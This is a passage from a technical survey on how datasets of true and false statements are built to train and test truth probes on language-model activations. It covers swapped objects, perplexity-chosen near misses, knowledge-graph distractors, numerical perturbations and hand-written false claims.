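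Balancing the objects can't remove this cue. Even if "Angelo" appeared equally often as a correct and a wrong answer, the true name would still look more like its subject. A probe trained on other relations would have to learn from those relations to use the resemblance. It might do so from the family-name relation, which is also among the 37, if the training set includes it.

The dataset also inherits errors from its source. Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is the singer Katy Perry, who divorced Russell Brand in 2012, so the statement labelled true is out of date. Despite the selection, some of the 37 relations also allow more than one correct answer. One is "speaks the language", and Marie Curie spoke both Polish and French. If a database listed only Polish, a swap could produce "Marie Curie speaks the language French" with the label false. Errors like these limit the score of even a probe that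 detects truth perfectly.

### CounterFact's borrowed answers

CounterFact is another common source of swapped objects. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built it to test model editing, not for truth probes. Model editing changes a fact stored in a language model by altering the model's weights. They needed false facts to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist).

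Each record starts with a fact from ParaRel, a collection of Wikidata triples with handwritten sentence templates. The false object comes from a weighted random draw among ParaRel facts with the same relation, so it is a true answer for some other subject. The description of the draw doesn't give the weights, so it is unclear how closely the false objects match the true ones in frequency. This could matter because the 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, so many objects appear many times.

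Meng and colleagues wanted difficult edits, so they aimed for false objects that the model gave a lower probability than the true ones. But on 7,500 test records, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability 22% of the time. The larger GPT-J, tested on 2,000 records, did so 16% of the time. The training data for a probe on either model would therefore include many facts that the model gets wrong.

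Marks and Tegmark turned CounterFact into a truth dataset of 31,960 statements. They kept the records that form complete sentences, used both the true and the false version of each, and added a full stop at the end. The dataset includes the true statement "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" and the false statement "The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity."

Some of the labels may be wrong because ParaRel lists several true objects for some subjects. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) cites the SNES-CD, a video game console that ParaRel lists once as produced by Sony and once as produced by Nintendo. Replacing Sony with Nintendo would create another true statement and label it false. The paper removed the official-language relation because 280 of its 900 entries were such duplicates. In the other relations, duplicates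 affected at most 10% of entries, and the paper removed only the duplicates.

*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) also starts from ParaRel but chooses among possible swaps differently. It takes candidate objects from the same category as the true one, so that another city replaces a city, and keeps the four to which GPT-2 XL assigns the lowest probability. The paper studies what models do when a text contradicts what they have learned, so strong contradictions are useful there. In a truth-probing dataset, the same rule would make nearly every false statement surprising as well as false, so training on it would not teach a probe to tell the two apart. Keeping the four most likely candidates would instead produce more plausible false statements.

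## How is a plausible near miss chosen, and is it harder to detect?

Random draws and swaps sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, but choosing near misses on purpose requires some measure of how close a false statement is to the true one. Researchers have used a language model's own probabilities, the links in a knowledge graph, and the judgement of people who write exam questions.

These measures can give different results. Kraków is a near miss for Marie Curie's birthplace because it resembles Warsaw, while Paris is a near miss because she lived and worked there. A language model might give either city a high probability.

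### Low perplexity under the probed model

Servedio and colleagues wanted to replace the absurd falsehoods in the True-False dataset, such as the flying zebra. They kept its tables and templates but changed how they picked the wrong value. For each fact, their method works like this:

1. Fill the template with every value that the property takes anywhere in the dataset. For a city's country, this might give one true sentence and 200 false ones. Call the whole set $C$.
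2. Compute the perplexity of each sentence under the model that the probe will read.
3. Rank the sentences from lowest to highest perplexity. Drop the fact unless the true sentence is among the first $\alpha|C|$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value in the paper, the true sentence has to rank in the top tenth.
4. Keep only the false sentences whose perplexity is below $(1+\beta)$ times that of the true one. Here $\beta$ is also 0.1. Call the remaining set $C^{*}$.
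5. Rescale the perplexities to run from 0 to 1 and convert them into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{NormPP}(c)=\frac{PP(c)-\min_{C}PP}{\max_{C}PP-\min_{C}PP},\qquad P(c)=\frac{e^{-\mathrm{NormPP}(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C^{*}}e^{-\mathrm{NormPP}(c')}}.$$

6. Keep the ten most probable sentences (top-k sampling), cut these to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 (nucleus sampling), and draw one.

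The rank filter in step 3 is meant to remove facts the model hasn't learned, on the assumption that a model assigns low perplexity to facts it has learned. The cutoff in step 4 imitates a case where the model could easily produce either the truth or the error.

Suppose a true sentence has a perplexity of 20 and its three false candidates have perplexities of 18, 21 and 40. This example leaves out the rank filter because four sentences are too few for it. The cutoff is $1.1\times20=22$.

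| Perplexity of the false sentence | Below 22? | NormPP | $e^{-\mathrm{NormPP}}$ | Chance of selection | Chance without the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 21 | yes | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 40 | no | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.16 |

Step 6 changes nothing here, because it takes both remaining sentences to reach 0.9.

The cutoff does more than the weighting to exclude implausible candidates. Without it, the implausible sentence would still be selected about one time in six. The weights only range from 1 down to $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, so the most plausible candidate is never more than 2.7 times as likely to be selected as the least plausible one, however absurd that one is. An absurd candidate also makes the other candidates' weights more similar, because the rescaling in step 5 uses the highest perplexity in the whole of $C$. If the third candidate had a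 perplexity of 400 instead of 40, the other two would have almost equal chances.

### Which facts survive the filters?

A 10% difference in perplexity sounds small, but perplexity averages over the whole sentence. If the true and false sentences both have $n$ tokens and differ only in the object, the cutoff amounts to

$$\frac{P(\text{false object})}{P(\text{true object})}>1.1^{-n}.$$

For a sentence of nine tokens, the wrong object has to be at least 42% as probable as the right one. If the model gives the right object a probability above about 0.70, no wrong object can meet this cutoff, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. The cutoff therefore removes the facts the model predicts with the highest probability, and the rank filter removes those it seems not to have learned.

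The rank filter is also very strict when a property has few values. An element's standard state gives only three sentences, so $\alpha|C|$ is 0.3. No fact could pass that cutoff as written. If the code rounds it up to 1, a fact passes only when the true sentence has the lowest perplexity of the three.

Names of different lengths distort the comparison in another way. After "Bosnia", a model can predict "and Herzegovina" with near certainty, and these easy tokens lower the sentence's perplexity. If a true sentence has nine tokens and a perplexity of 20, a false one with two extra tokens that the model predicts perfectly could be about 1,100 times less probable and still pass the cutoff.

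This may contribute to a problem Servedio and colleagues noticed, in which the models gave certain objects low perplexity whatever the subject was. The method will tend to pick those objects repeatedly, making them more common in the false sentences than in the true ones. Marks and Tegmark tried to avoid this kind of imbalance by matching frequencies.

The falsehoods depend on the model's perplexities, so each model gets its own dataset. Two models' scores on these near misses therefore come from different tests.

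### Neighbours in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can supply near misses that are the same for every model. Bai, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *KGQuiz*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, defined four ways to choose a wrong object:

- The random method draws any entity that has no link to the subject.
- Semantic similarity starts with a batch of these random entities, compares their names with the true object's name using a text encoder, and keeps the most similar one.
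- Relation sharing draws from entities that appear elsewhere with the same relation, much like drawing from the same column of a table.
- Network proximity draws from entities that have a direct link to the subject.

For Marie Curie's birthplace, semantic similarity might produce Kraków, relation sharing might produce Ulm, and network proximity might produce Paris. But network proximity isn't limited to places, so it could also produce "Marie Curie was born in polonium".

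*CoDEx* chose near misses using models trained to predict missing links in a knowledge graph. A candidate had to have the same type as the true object, appear among a model's top ten predictions, and be absent from the graph. These models are meant to find true facts that the graph lacks, so some of their top predictions will be true, and the candidates had to be labelled by hand.

*HaSa* (2023) removed 30% of the facts from two benchmark graphs and measured how often the supposedly false triples were really true. Choosing harder false triples produced far more of these errors than simple sampling did.

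Bai and colleagues hand-checked 20 statements from each of their four methods for generating falsehoods, and all were false. But 20 correct labels per method are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

### Wrong options from exam questions

Exam writers already produce near misses, because a multiple-choice question needs wrong options that could tempt a student. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) used these wrong options to study how language models respond when a user's question contains a mistake. Its statements come from a multilingual version of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

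The researchers kept only the 3,423 questions with a blank to fill or an unfinished sentence to complete. "Beijing is the capital of ...", with the options China, Japan, Korea and Thailand, gives one true statement and three false ones. They then removed long statements and questions whose options depend on each other, such as "A and C only" or "None of the above". They also removed questions about which option is "most" likely, because these require a comparison and don't work as separate true-or-false statements. After further cleaning, 1,756 questions remained. Each had four options in five languages, which gave 35,120 statements.

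Exams ask for the best answer, so a wrong option can be true on its own. An invented question might begin "Marie Curie is remembered for ..." and have the options "her discovery of polonium" and "her work in Paris". A student should choose polonium, but the other option isn't clearly false. *Pushback in a Haystack* acknowledges that MMLU's answer key also contains errors.

The dataset was not made for truth probes, and it has three false statements for every true one, so a classifier that called everything false would be right 75% of the time. Picking one wrong option per question would fix this. Other cues might remain, for example if exam writers word the correct option more carefully and make it longer. The dataset also doesn't show how plausible the options are to a model. A distractor that fools students may have a very low probability under a model trained on the textbook.

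### How well do probes detect near misses?

Servedio and colleagues trained Azaria and Mitchell's probe once on the original random substitutions and once on their own near misses. They tested both versions on the near misses. These are the accuracies at layer 16 of Llama 2-7B:

| Topic | Near-miss sentences, half of them true | Trained on random substitutions | Trained on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
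| Cities | 674 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inventions | 336 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chemical elements | 118 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 116 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 326 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The original probe averaged 0.83 on random substitutions from the same five topics, about nine points higher than on the near misses. Nearly half of that difference comes from animals, where accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.58, while accuracy on cities hardly changed. This fits the idea that the probe had been detecting absurdity in the animal sentences, since that topic had some of the strangest falsehoods.

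The other model in the study, OPT-6.7B, shows a similar fall. At its best layer, the average for a probe trained on random substitutions went from 0.72 to 0.65.

These results suggest that near misses are harder for a probe, but the near-miss sets contain different facts as well as different falsehoods. Only 1,570 sentences remain, compared with 5,472 in the original five topics. Removing facts the model hasn't learned should make the test easier, while removing those it predicts confidently should make it harder. Some of the nine points could therefore come from losing the easiest facts. Testing the probe on random substitutions for only the remaining facts would separate the effect of changing the facts from the effect of using near misses.

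The small sets also make the scores imprecise. The margin of error is about nine points either way for the 116 animal sentences, and about three points for the average over the five topics.

So the advantage of training on near misses, 0.77 against 0.74, may be due to chance. It also appears only at layer 16. The probe trained on random substitutions did better by two to seven points at layers 20, 24 and 28, and the two were equal at the last layer. But the near-miss training set was much smaller, which may have worsened that probe's performance.

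The probe trained on random substitutions must be using something other than the perplexity of the whole sentence. In the near-miss sets, the false sentences often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a rule that treated the less surprising sentence as true would often fail. The probe still reached 0.74 on those sets.

Exam-style questions give weaker evidence in the same direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on four datasets using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the True-False dataset, AUROC was at least 0.96. The other three datasets pair a question with a right or wrong answer. They include MMLU and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and the lowest AUROC among the three was 0.75.

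More plausible wrong answers could explain the gap, but so could harder facts, questions that need reasoning, or the change from plain statements to questions with answers. Haller and colleagues also found that probe scores fell fastest on MMLU when they altered the text with typos, unusual word order or translation. They retrained the probes on the altered text each time, so the fall wasn't just a failure of probes trained on the original text to transfer.

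### Do models reject plausible falsehoods more easily?

However, when Park and colleagues asked models directly in the SWORD tests, same-property falsehoods were no harder to reject than random ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash rejected 88% of the same-property falsehoods and 79% of the random ones made by replacing the object in English statements.

The implication for near misses depends on how the same-property falsehoods were chosen, which the published definition leaves unclear. It describes the new object as one "sharing property *P* with same *S*", where *S* is the subject. Read literally, this would produce true statements. For example, Curie's two Nobel Prizes share the property "award received" with the same subject, so replacing one with the other gives another true statement. Park and colleagues also discarded every altered triple they found in Wikidata,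 which would have removed all such replacements.

The description makes sense if the new object is borrowed from another subject with the same property, as with object swaps or relation sharing in *KGQuiz*. The benchmark replaces subjects in a similar way.

Park and colleagues found that these same-property replacements were, on average, closer to the originals than random ones were. They measured closeness with node2vec, which takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to entities with similar surroundings. But the method for choosing replacements doesn't select the closest wrong answer. Ulm, Montevideo and Kraków could all replace Warsaw, provided each is someone's birthplace. The experiment therefore mostly compares nonsense with sensible errors, and gives less evidence about whether Kraków is harder to reject than Montevideo.

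There are several other possible explanations for the result:

- **"Unsure" answers.** The models could answer "unsure", and the scoring counted this as wrong. If nonsense produced more of these answers, it would look harder to reject. But the pattern barely changes without them. A recount from the published accuracies gives 61 of 80 comparisons with "unsure" counted as wrong, slightly more than the 59 in the text, and 60 with it left out. The scoring does matter for individual models. For Qwen3-14B, leaving out "unsure" raises the rejection rate for random subjects in English from 64% to 85%.
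- **Sentences written by Gemini.** Gemini-2.5-Flash turned the triples into sentences and was also one of the five models tested. It favoured the pattern in all 16 of its comparisons. Without it, the count is 43 of 64. Gemini may also have softened some nonsensical triples when asked to make grammatical sentences out of them, which would affect the other models too.
- **A habit of answering "false".** Qwen3-14B accepted only 22% of the true statements in Korean. When a model rejects most statements, its success on false ones reveals little about what it knows.
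- **Familiar names.** A random entity may be obscure, while the objects of a property include many countries, languages and professions. Models may find it easier to reject an error about something that appeared often in their training data.

Accidental truths are more likely among same-property replacements, and they probably have the opposite effect. A model that correctly accepted one would be marked wrong, so the real advantage of plausible falsehoods could be somewhat larger than the scores indicate.

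The 80 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they all use the same 500 facts. The pattern was clear for Gemini and Llama 3.1, mixed for the two Qwen3 models, and absent for Mistral Nemo, whose comparisons split evenly.

Bai and colleagues found the opposite order. They tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, on true-or-false questions. Random falsehoods were the easiest to detect, followed by those chosen by semantic similarity, relation sharing and network proximity. Relation sharing is close to the method Park and colleagues used, so the two studies have conflicting results on nearly the same comparison. The studies used different models and graphs. Bai and colleagues also put the bare triple into the question instead of a sentence written by Gemini, and gave the models one worked example. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

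### Does detection improve with distance from the truth?

Neither prompting study shows how well a probe would detect near misses. A direct test would be to train a truth probe and measure its accuracy on falsehoods that differ from the same facts by varying amounts. Two studies of activations come close to this.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent the plausibility of events. They sorted events into four categories. For example, chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using "yesterday" is inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between activations at the full stop, much as a difference-in-means probe does. They then tested these directions on other datasets.

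Directions that separate inconceivable events from the rest appeared in smaller models, in earlier layers and earlier in training than the other directions. The direction separating probable from impossible events appeared next, followed by the one separating probable from improbable events, and then the one separating improbable from impossible events. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted events at least as well as sentence probability did.

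"Marie Curie was born in *Top Gun*" resembles the inconceivable sentences. A probe trained on falsehoods like this could learn to detect nonsense, which is among the easiest distinctions to find in the activations. "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" removes this shortcut because being born in Kraków is ordinary. But Lepori and colleagues didn't test factual truth, so their results only show which cue a probe would lose when the falsehoods become sensible.

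In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) directly varied how far false answers were from the correct ones. They added errors of three sizes to correct answers for multiplication problems, questions about the year of an event, and word-counting tasks. They then computed simple statistics from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as how spread out a text's activations are and how strongly each token attends to itself, but didn't train a probe.

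Larger errors were generally easier to detect. For multiplication, the AUROC of the spread measure rose from 0.88 for the smallest errors to 0.92 for the largest. For years, the attention measure rose from 0.61 to 0.75. These scores are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that did best on the test data. Error size here is purely numerical distance, and there is no equally simple way to measure how far wrong Kraków is when the correct answer is Warsaw.

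## What happens when only a number is changed?

Numerical perturbation makes a true statement false by changing a number, date or quantity in it, such as replacing 1867 with 1869 as Marie Curie's birth year. The size of the error is easy to choose because two numbers have an obvious distance between them, unlike two names such as Kraków and Warsaw. It is harder to decide how large the error must be to make the statement clearly false. Numbers also have their own surface cues, such as their number of digits.

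### Absolute and relative offsets

An absolute offset adds or subtracts a fixed amount, while a relative offset changes the number by a percentage. Neither works for every kind of fact, as these examples show. The populations are invented.

| Rule | Hydrogen's atomic number, 1 | Curie's birth year, 1867 | A city's population, 1,860,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 3 | 1869 | 1,860,002 |
| Add 10% | 1.1 | 2054 | 2,046,000 |
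| Random number with as many digits | 7 | 5203 | 7,318,554 |
| Value from another row | 34 | 1879 | 340,000 |

Adding 2 to hydrogen's atomic number gives lithium's, but adding 2 to a population figure doesn't make it false. Adding 10% does make the population figure false, but it gives an impossible atomic number and a birth year in the future.

Changing a year by a percentage makes little sense because the calendar starts at an arbitrary point. Temperatures have the same problem. Adding 10% to 20 °C gives 22 °C, but adding 10% to the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 68 °F, gives 74.8 °F, or about 23.8 °C.

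Units also matter because the size of a quantity depends on both its number and its unit. Replacing "5 miles" with "8 kilometres" changes the number but leaves the statement true, at least to the nearest kilometre. Replacing it with "5 kilometres" makes the statement false, even though the number is the same.

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, used several of these rules to test whether language models can check numerical claims. They took true claims from fact-checking sources, altered the numbers, checked the results by hand, and asked models to compare each claim with a piece of evidence. Their edits included:

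- raising the number by 10% and writing it in words
- multiplying it by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, rounding the result and adding "about"
- giving a range that misses the true value, such as "between 30 and 40 percent" for 25 percent
- drawing a random number with as many digits, such as 423,823 for 100,000
- putting a minus sign in front of a percentage

They did not apply the 10% rule to dates.

### When is a wrong figure clearly false?

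An element's atomic number is the number of protons in the nucleus of each of its atoms. This is a fixed whole number, so an error of even one makes a statement of it false.

A city's population changes every day, and sources count it in different years. The figure depends even more on where the city's boundary is drawn. Paris has about 2 million people within its city limits but more than 10 million in the wider urban area, so "Paris has 10 million inhabitants" is not clearly false, even though the number is about five times the city's official figure.

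A cautious way to choose a false number is to take the lowest and highest figures from reputable sources, widen that range to allow for rounding, and pick a number outside it. Suppose sources put a city's population between 1.79 and 1.86 million, and the sentence rounds to the nearest 100,000. Any figure from about 1.74 to 1.91 million could then count as true. Adding 2% to the highest source figure gives 1.90 million, which is still within the wider range, but adding 10% gives 2.05 million, which is outside it.

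People can disagree about whether even a 10% error makes a claim false. In Aarnes and Setty's tests, a model treated the difference between $300,000 in the evidence and $330,000 in the claim as minor. When the prompt included examples of altered claims, the model treated it as a significant mismatch. A careless reader might also consider the difference minor if the claim said "about $330,000".

Adding a date and a boundary, as in "At the 2020 census, the municipality had 1,860,000 inhabitants", makes a statement more exact. But the model is less likely to have learned such a specific figure, so a probe might fail because the model never learned it.

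Years fall between these cases. Curie's birth year is well documented, so 1869 is clearly wrong. Historians' dates for Plato's birth differ by several years, so changing one by two years might produce another accepted date.

### Atomic numbers in the True-False dataset

"Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" comes from the True-False dataset, which makes false statements by replacing the correct value with one from another row, chosen at random. Selenium's atomic number is 34. No two elements share an atomic number, so this method can't produce a true statement by accident. Each number also appears about equally often in true and false statements, so the number alone doesn't reveal the label.

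However, the random numbers are usually far from the correct ones. If the table included all 118 known elements, the average error would be about 40, and only 3% of the false numbers would be within two of the correct number. A model that knew each atomic number only to within five could reject about 92% of these false statements.

An easy way to make closer falsehoods is to swap the atomic numbers of neighbouring elements, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 117 with 118. The false numbers are then all off by exactly one, half too high and half too low, and every number appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. Rejecting these falsehoods requires knowing an element's exact number, not just roughly how heavy it is.

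The published results don't show how well Azaria and Mitchell's probe classified sentences about atomic numbers, because its accuracy of 0.69 is for all the element sentences together. If a fifth of them were about atomic numbers, the probe's accuracy could have been 0.50 (chance) on those and 0.74 on the rest, or 1.00 on those and 0.61 on the rest.

The pooled score shows that a probe trained on other topics did better than chance on elements overall, but not whether small numerical errors are harder to detect than large ones. The near misses that Servedio and colleagues made for elements don't show this either. They chose the false values by perplexity, and a model may find 34 more probable than 2 in a sentence about hydrogen, although 2 is much closer to the true value. Their element score also combines several properties.

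### Comparisons with the numbers reversed

Marks and Tegmark avoided the problem of approximate facts by building *larger_than* from comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Swapping the two numbers in a true comparison makes it false, so the dataset needs no offset or list of wrong answers.

The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which leaves 45. Each can come first, followed by any of the other 44, so there are $45\times44=1{,}980$ ordered pairs, half of which make true statements.

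Each number word appears in 44 true statements and 44 false ones, so its presence alone doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Its position is informative, though, because every statement that begins with "ninety-nine" is true and every statement that begins with "fifty-one" is false.

By this reference's own calculation, a rule that reads only the first number is right about 76% of the time. Rank the numbers from 1 to 45. If the first number has rank $r$, then $r-1$ of its 44 statements are true and $45-r$ are false. Choosing the more common label each time gives

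$$\sum_{r=1}^{45}\max(r-1,\,45-r)=1{,}496$$

correct answers out of 1,980. In practice, the rule labels a statement true if it begins with a number above seventy-five. A rule that reads only the second number does equally well in reverse. Randomly holding back a fifth of the statements for testing would not expose either rule, because the same numbers appear in both parts.

A probe that uses both numbers can do even better. In *larger_than*, a statement is true exactly when the first number is bigger than the second, so a probe could get every answer right by detecting which number is bigger, without detecting truth itself.

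The companion dataset, *smaller_than*, has the same 1,980 pairs with "smaller" in place of "larger", so every label flips. If the two datasets are combined to train a probe, each first number appears in 44 true statements and 44 false ones, and the first-number rule's accuracy falls to exactly 50%. Knowing which number is larger is also no longer enough to determine the label.

The truth of a statement now depends on the combination of the numbers' order and the word "larger" or "smaller". Let $d=1$ if the first number is bigger and $d=-1$ if it is smaller, and let $s=1$ for "larger" and $s=-1$ for "smaller". A statement is true when $sd=1$. A linear probe with only $s$ and $d$ as inputs can compute any weighted sum of them, but not their product. Without a constant term, its scores for the two true combinations, $s=d=1$ and $s=d=-1$, are exact opposites, so it gets one of them wrong. The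 same happens with the two false combinations, so its accuracy is 50%. A constant term could raise this to 75%. The probe can do better than that only if the model itself has already combined the two pieces of information.

Marks and Tegmark saw signs of this combination only in their largest model, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where true and false statements separated in a common direction across the two datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they separated in opposite directions, which is consistent with the model representing the order of the numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". Adding *smaller_than* to the training data improved the probes' average accuracy on other datasets.

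### Number size on an uneven scale

Marks and Tegmark left out smaller numbers because LLaMA-13B did not represent number size on an even scale. Its representations of one and ten differed considerably more than those of fifty and sixty. With small numbers included, differences in size dominated the plots and hid other structure.

A logarithmic scale has this property because pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart on it. The distance from one to ten, for example, is nearly 13 times the distance from fifty to sixty. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct layers where the pattern was clearest, a logarithmic scale explained 83–88% of the variation in distances between activations, compared with 14–32% for an even scale. *Number Representations in LLMs*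 (2025) reports a similar compression.

A fixed offset would therefore change the activations much more for small numbers than for large ones. Adding 5 to an atomic number of 1 multiplies it by six, but adding 5 to 100 increases it by only 5%. A dataset built this way would mix easy and hard falsehoods, and a probe trained on it might learn mostly from the small numbers. A relative offset would make the changes more even for quantities where percentages make sense.

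This conclusion applies mainly to a model's rough representation of a number's size. A model that has memorised Curie's birth year may reject 1869 as easily as 1969, because both differ from the year it learned. Cacioli also found that the layers with the clearest logarithmic pattern were not the ones that affected the model's comparisons most. Other researchers have found different patterns, including an evenly spaced scale and a separate circular code for each digit.

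### Digits, round numbers and impossible values

Some cues come from how the false numbers are generated. True figures often end in zeros, while a random replacement such as 423,823 usually doesn't, so a probe could learn to classify round numbers as true. If the dataset builder rounds only the false figures, round numbers become a cue for falsehood instead. Applying the same rounding to both would remove the cue.

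A number's first digit can also help show that it was made up. In many collections of real figures, about 30% begin with 1, a pattern called Benford's law. Cacioli found that whole numbers in a large sample of web text follow it closely. But if someone makes the false figures by drawing random numbers with a fixed number of digits, only one in nine begins with 1. In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, a rule that labels figures beginning with 1 true and all others false would then be right nearly 60% of the time. Taking the false figure from another row of the same table avoids this, because the true and false statements then both use real figures.

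Offsets can also change the number of digits. Adding 10% to 95 gives 104.5, and halving 150 gives 75. If offsets always increase the original number, false figures will have more digits on average, so it is safer to increase and decrease numbers equally often.

The effect of extra digits depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama-3 used a single token for 25 of Cacioli's 26 test numbers, while Mistral-7B split all of them into several. In a model that gives each digit its own token, changing 99 to 101 changes the value and adds a token. A small change in value can also replace more digits than a large one. Changing 1899 to 1900 moves the date by one year but replaces three digits, while changing 1867 to 1967 moves it by a century and replaces one.

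Changing a number can also produce an impossible value, such as an atomic number of 150 or a birth year of 2054, which a probe could reject without knowing anything about the particular element or person. Limiting the false numbers to the range of the true ones prevents most of these values, but the limits need care because hydrogen has the lowest atomic number, so any false value for it must be higher.

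When asked directly in Aarnes and Setty's tests without examples in the prompt, models rejected only 25–63% of claims with a minus sign added to a percentage. Many treated the sign as a typing error. A probe might still detect the unusual sign in the activations.

### Are larger errors easier to detect?

Aarnes and Setty's best evidence on error size comes from two edits that each produced 213 false claims, one by replacing a number with a random one and the other by increasing it by 10%. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3-70B rejected 91% of the claims with random numbers but only 69% of those with a 10% increase. All 11 model configurations tested this way rejected fewer of the claims with the smaller error.

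The 10% edit also put the number into words, but that probably doesn't explain the gap for Llama 3.3-70B. When the researchers put correct numbers into words, the model's accuracy on true claims fell by only one percentage point. But the models were given the correct figure in the evidence and gave written answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe can detect an error in a fact the model has to recall.

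Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether $5.7\times10^2$ or 580 is larger. One method used probes to estimate the size of each number and compared the estimates. It became less accurate when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%.

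A second probe, trained directly to predict which number was larger, also did worse on close numbers but usually better than the first method. It was right more than 90% of the time overall, while the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. So a probe can detect a difference even when the model answers incorrectly. But both numbers were in the question, whereas judging "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" requires the model to recall the correct number.

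Wrong arithmetic results are closer to false statements. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes to predict when Gemma 2 2B would add three-digit numbers incorrectly. In the later layers, most of the probes were more than 90% accurate. They used the activation at the equals sign, before the model had written its answer, so they were predicting errors rather than classifying finished statements.

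Sun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if its hundreds digit was wrong. Under this rule, answering 399 instead of 400 counts as an error, and so does answering 500 instead of 900. The result therefore doesn't show whether the probes detected large errors more easily.

Yeats and colleagues found larger numerical errors generally easier to detect, but they didn't train a probe. None of these studies isolates the effect of error size on a truth probe. To do that, researchers could take facts the model has learned, change each number by several different amounts, and compare the probe's accuracy for each error size. With dates, they might use errors of 1, 5, 20 and 100 years, keeping the same people for each error size and all false dates within the range of the true ones. For a simpler version of the test, they could use *larger_than* and break down the probe's accuracy by the gap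 between the two numbers.

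## What changes when false claims are written from scratch?

A false claim written from scratch, such as "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", has no true twin, so there is no shared content for the difference of means to cancel. Its formula becomes

$$\theta=(t-f)+(\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}),$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the averages of everything else in the true and false statements, including topic, length, tone and vocabulary.

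If the same writer produced both halves in the same way, the second term is only noise and shrinks as the dataset grows. With 306 statements in each half, its typical size in any one dimension is about 8% of the standard deviation between statements ($\sqrt{2/306}\approx0.08$). A consistent difference in length or tone between the halves would not shrink, and neither would a consistent trace of editing.

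Someone writing false claims from scratch isn't limited to the contents of a table. The claims can vary in form and include mistakes that people or models really make. Misconceptions are especially useful because they can help separate truth from what people commonly believe, which Marks and Tegmark acknowledge their simple, uncontroversial statements can't do. For example, many people believe that camels store water in their humps, but the humps contain fat.

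### Four sources of claims

The scientific-facts statements in the True-False dataset came from ChatGPT. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, collected statements from GPT-3 for the CommonClaim dataset. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote questions that people may answer wrongly because of misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. Servedio and colleagues used the probed model's own answers to TriviaQA quiz questions.

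| Source | Writer | What the writer had to produce | Who decided the labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | ChatGPT | true sentences and false sentences | ChatGPT, with two people checking | 612 sentences |
| CommonClaim | GPT-3 | interesting facts | two people per statement | 20,000 statements |
| TruthfulQA | researchers | true and false answers | the researchers | 817 questions |
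| TriviaQA answers | Llama 2-7B | correct answers | GPT-4o mini, using an answer key | 4,978 statements |

ChatGPT wrote its false sentences on request, so their tone could differ from that of the true ones. For CommonClaim and the TriviaQA answers, the true and false statements came from the same kind of prompt and were labelled afterwards, so no separate request for falsehoods could affect their style. Their wording can still differ, for instance if the model makes more mistakes on some topics than on others.

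Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe only on the other five topics before testing it on the scientific facts, so it couldn't have learned the style of ChatGPT's false sentences. A probe trained on the scientific facts could learn that style.

To build CommonClaim, Casper and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:". They removed the 15% of outputs that least resembled factual claims, as well as sentences with pronouns, numbers or fewer than four words. They also grouped the sentences by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups to keep the collection varied. One false statement in the dataset is "The child of identical twins is also a twin."

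Two contractors then judged whether each statement was true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They chose the same label for 60.5% of the statements. For 11.7%, one chose true and the other chose false.

Labels based on common knowledge can differ from the truth. "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" is labeled "true", although humps store fat. "The blue whale is the largest animal to have ever lived on Earth" is labeled "neither" because it isn't common knowledge. A probe trained on these labels could partly learn what people believe.

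Marks and Tegmark kept only the true and false statements on which the contractors agreed, then removed surplus true ones, which left 4,450. Filtering by agreement removes disputed statements but not misconceptions that both contractors shared. It also leaves some awkward cases, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which counts as true although cooks treat tomatoes as one.

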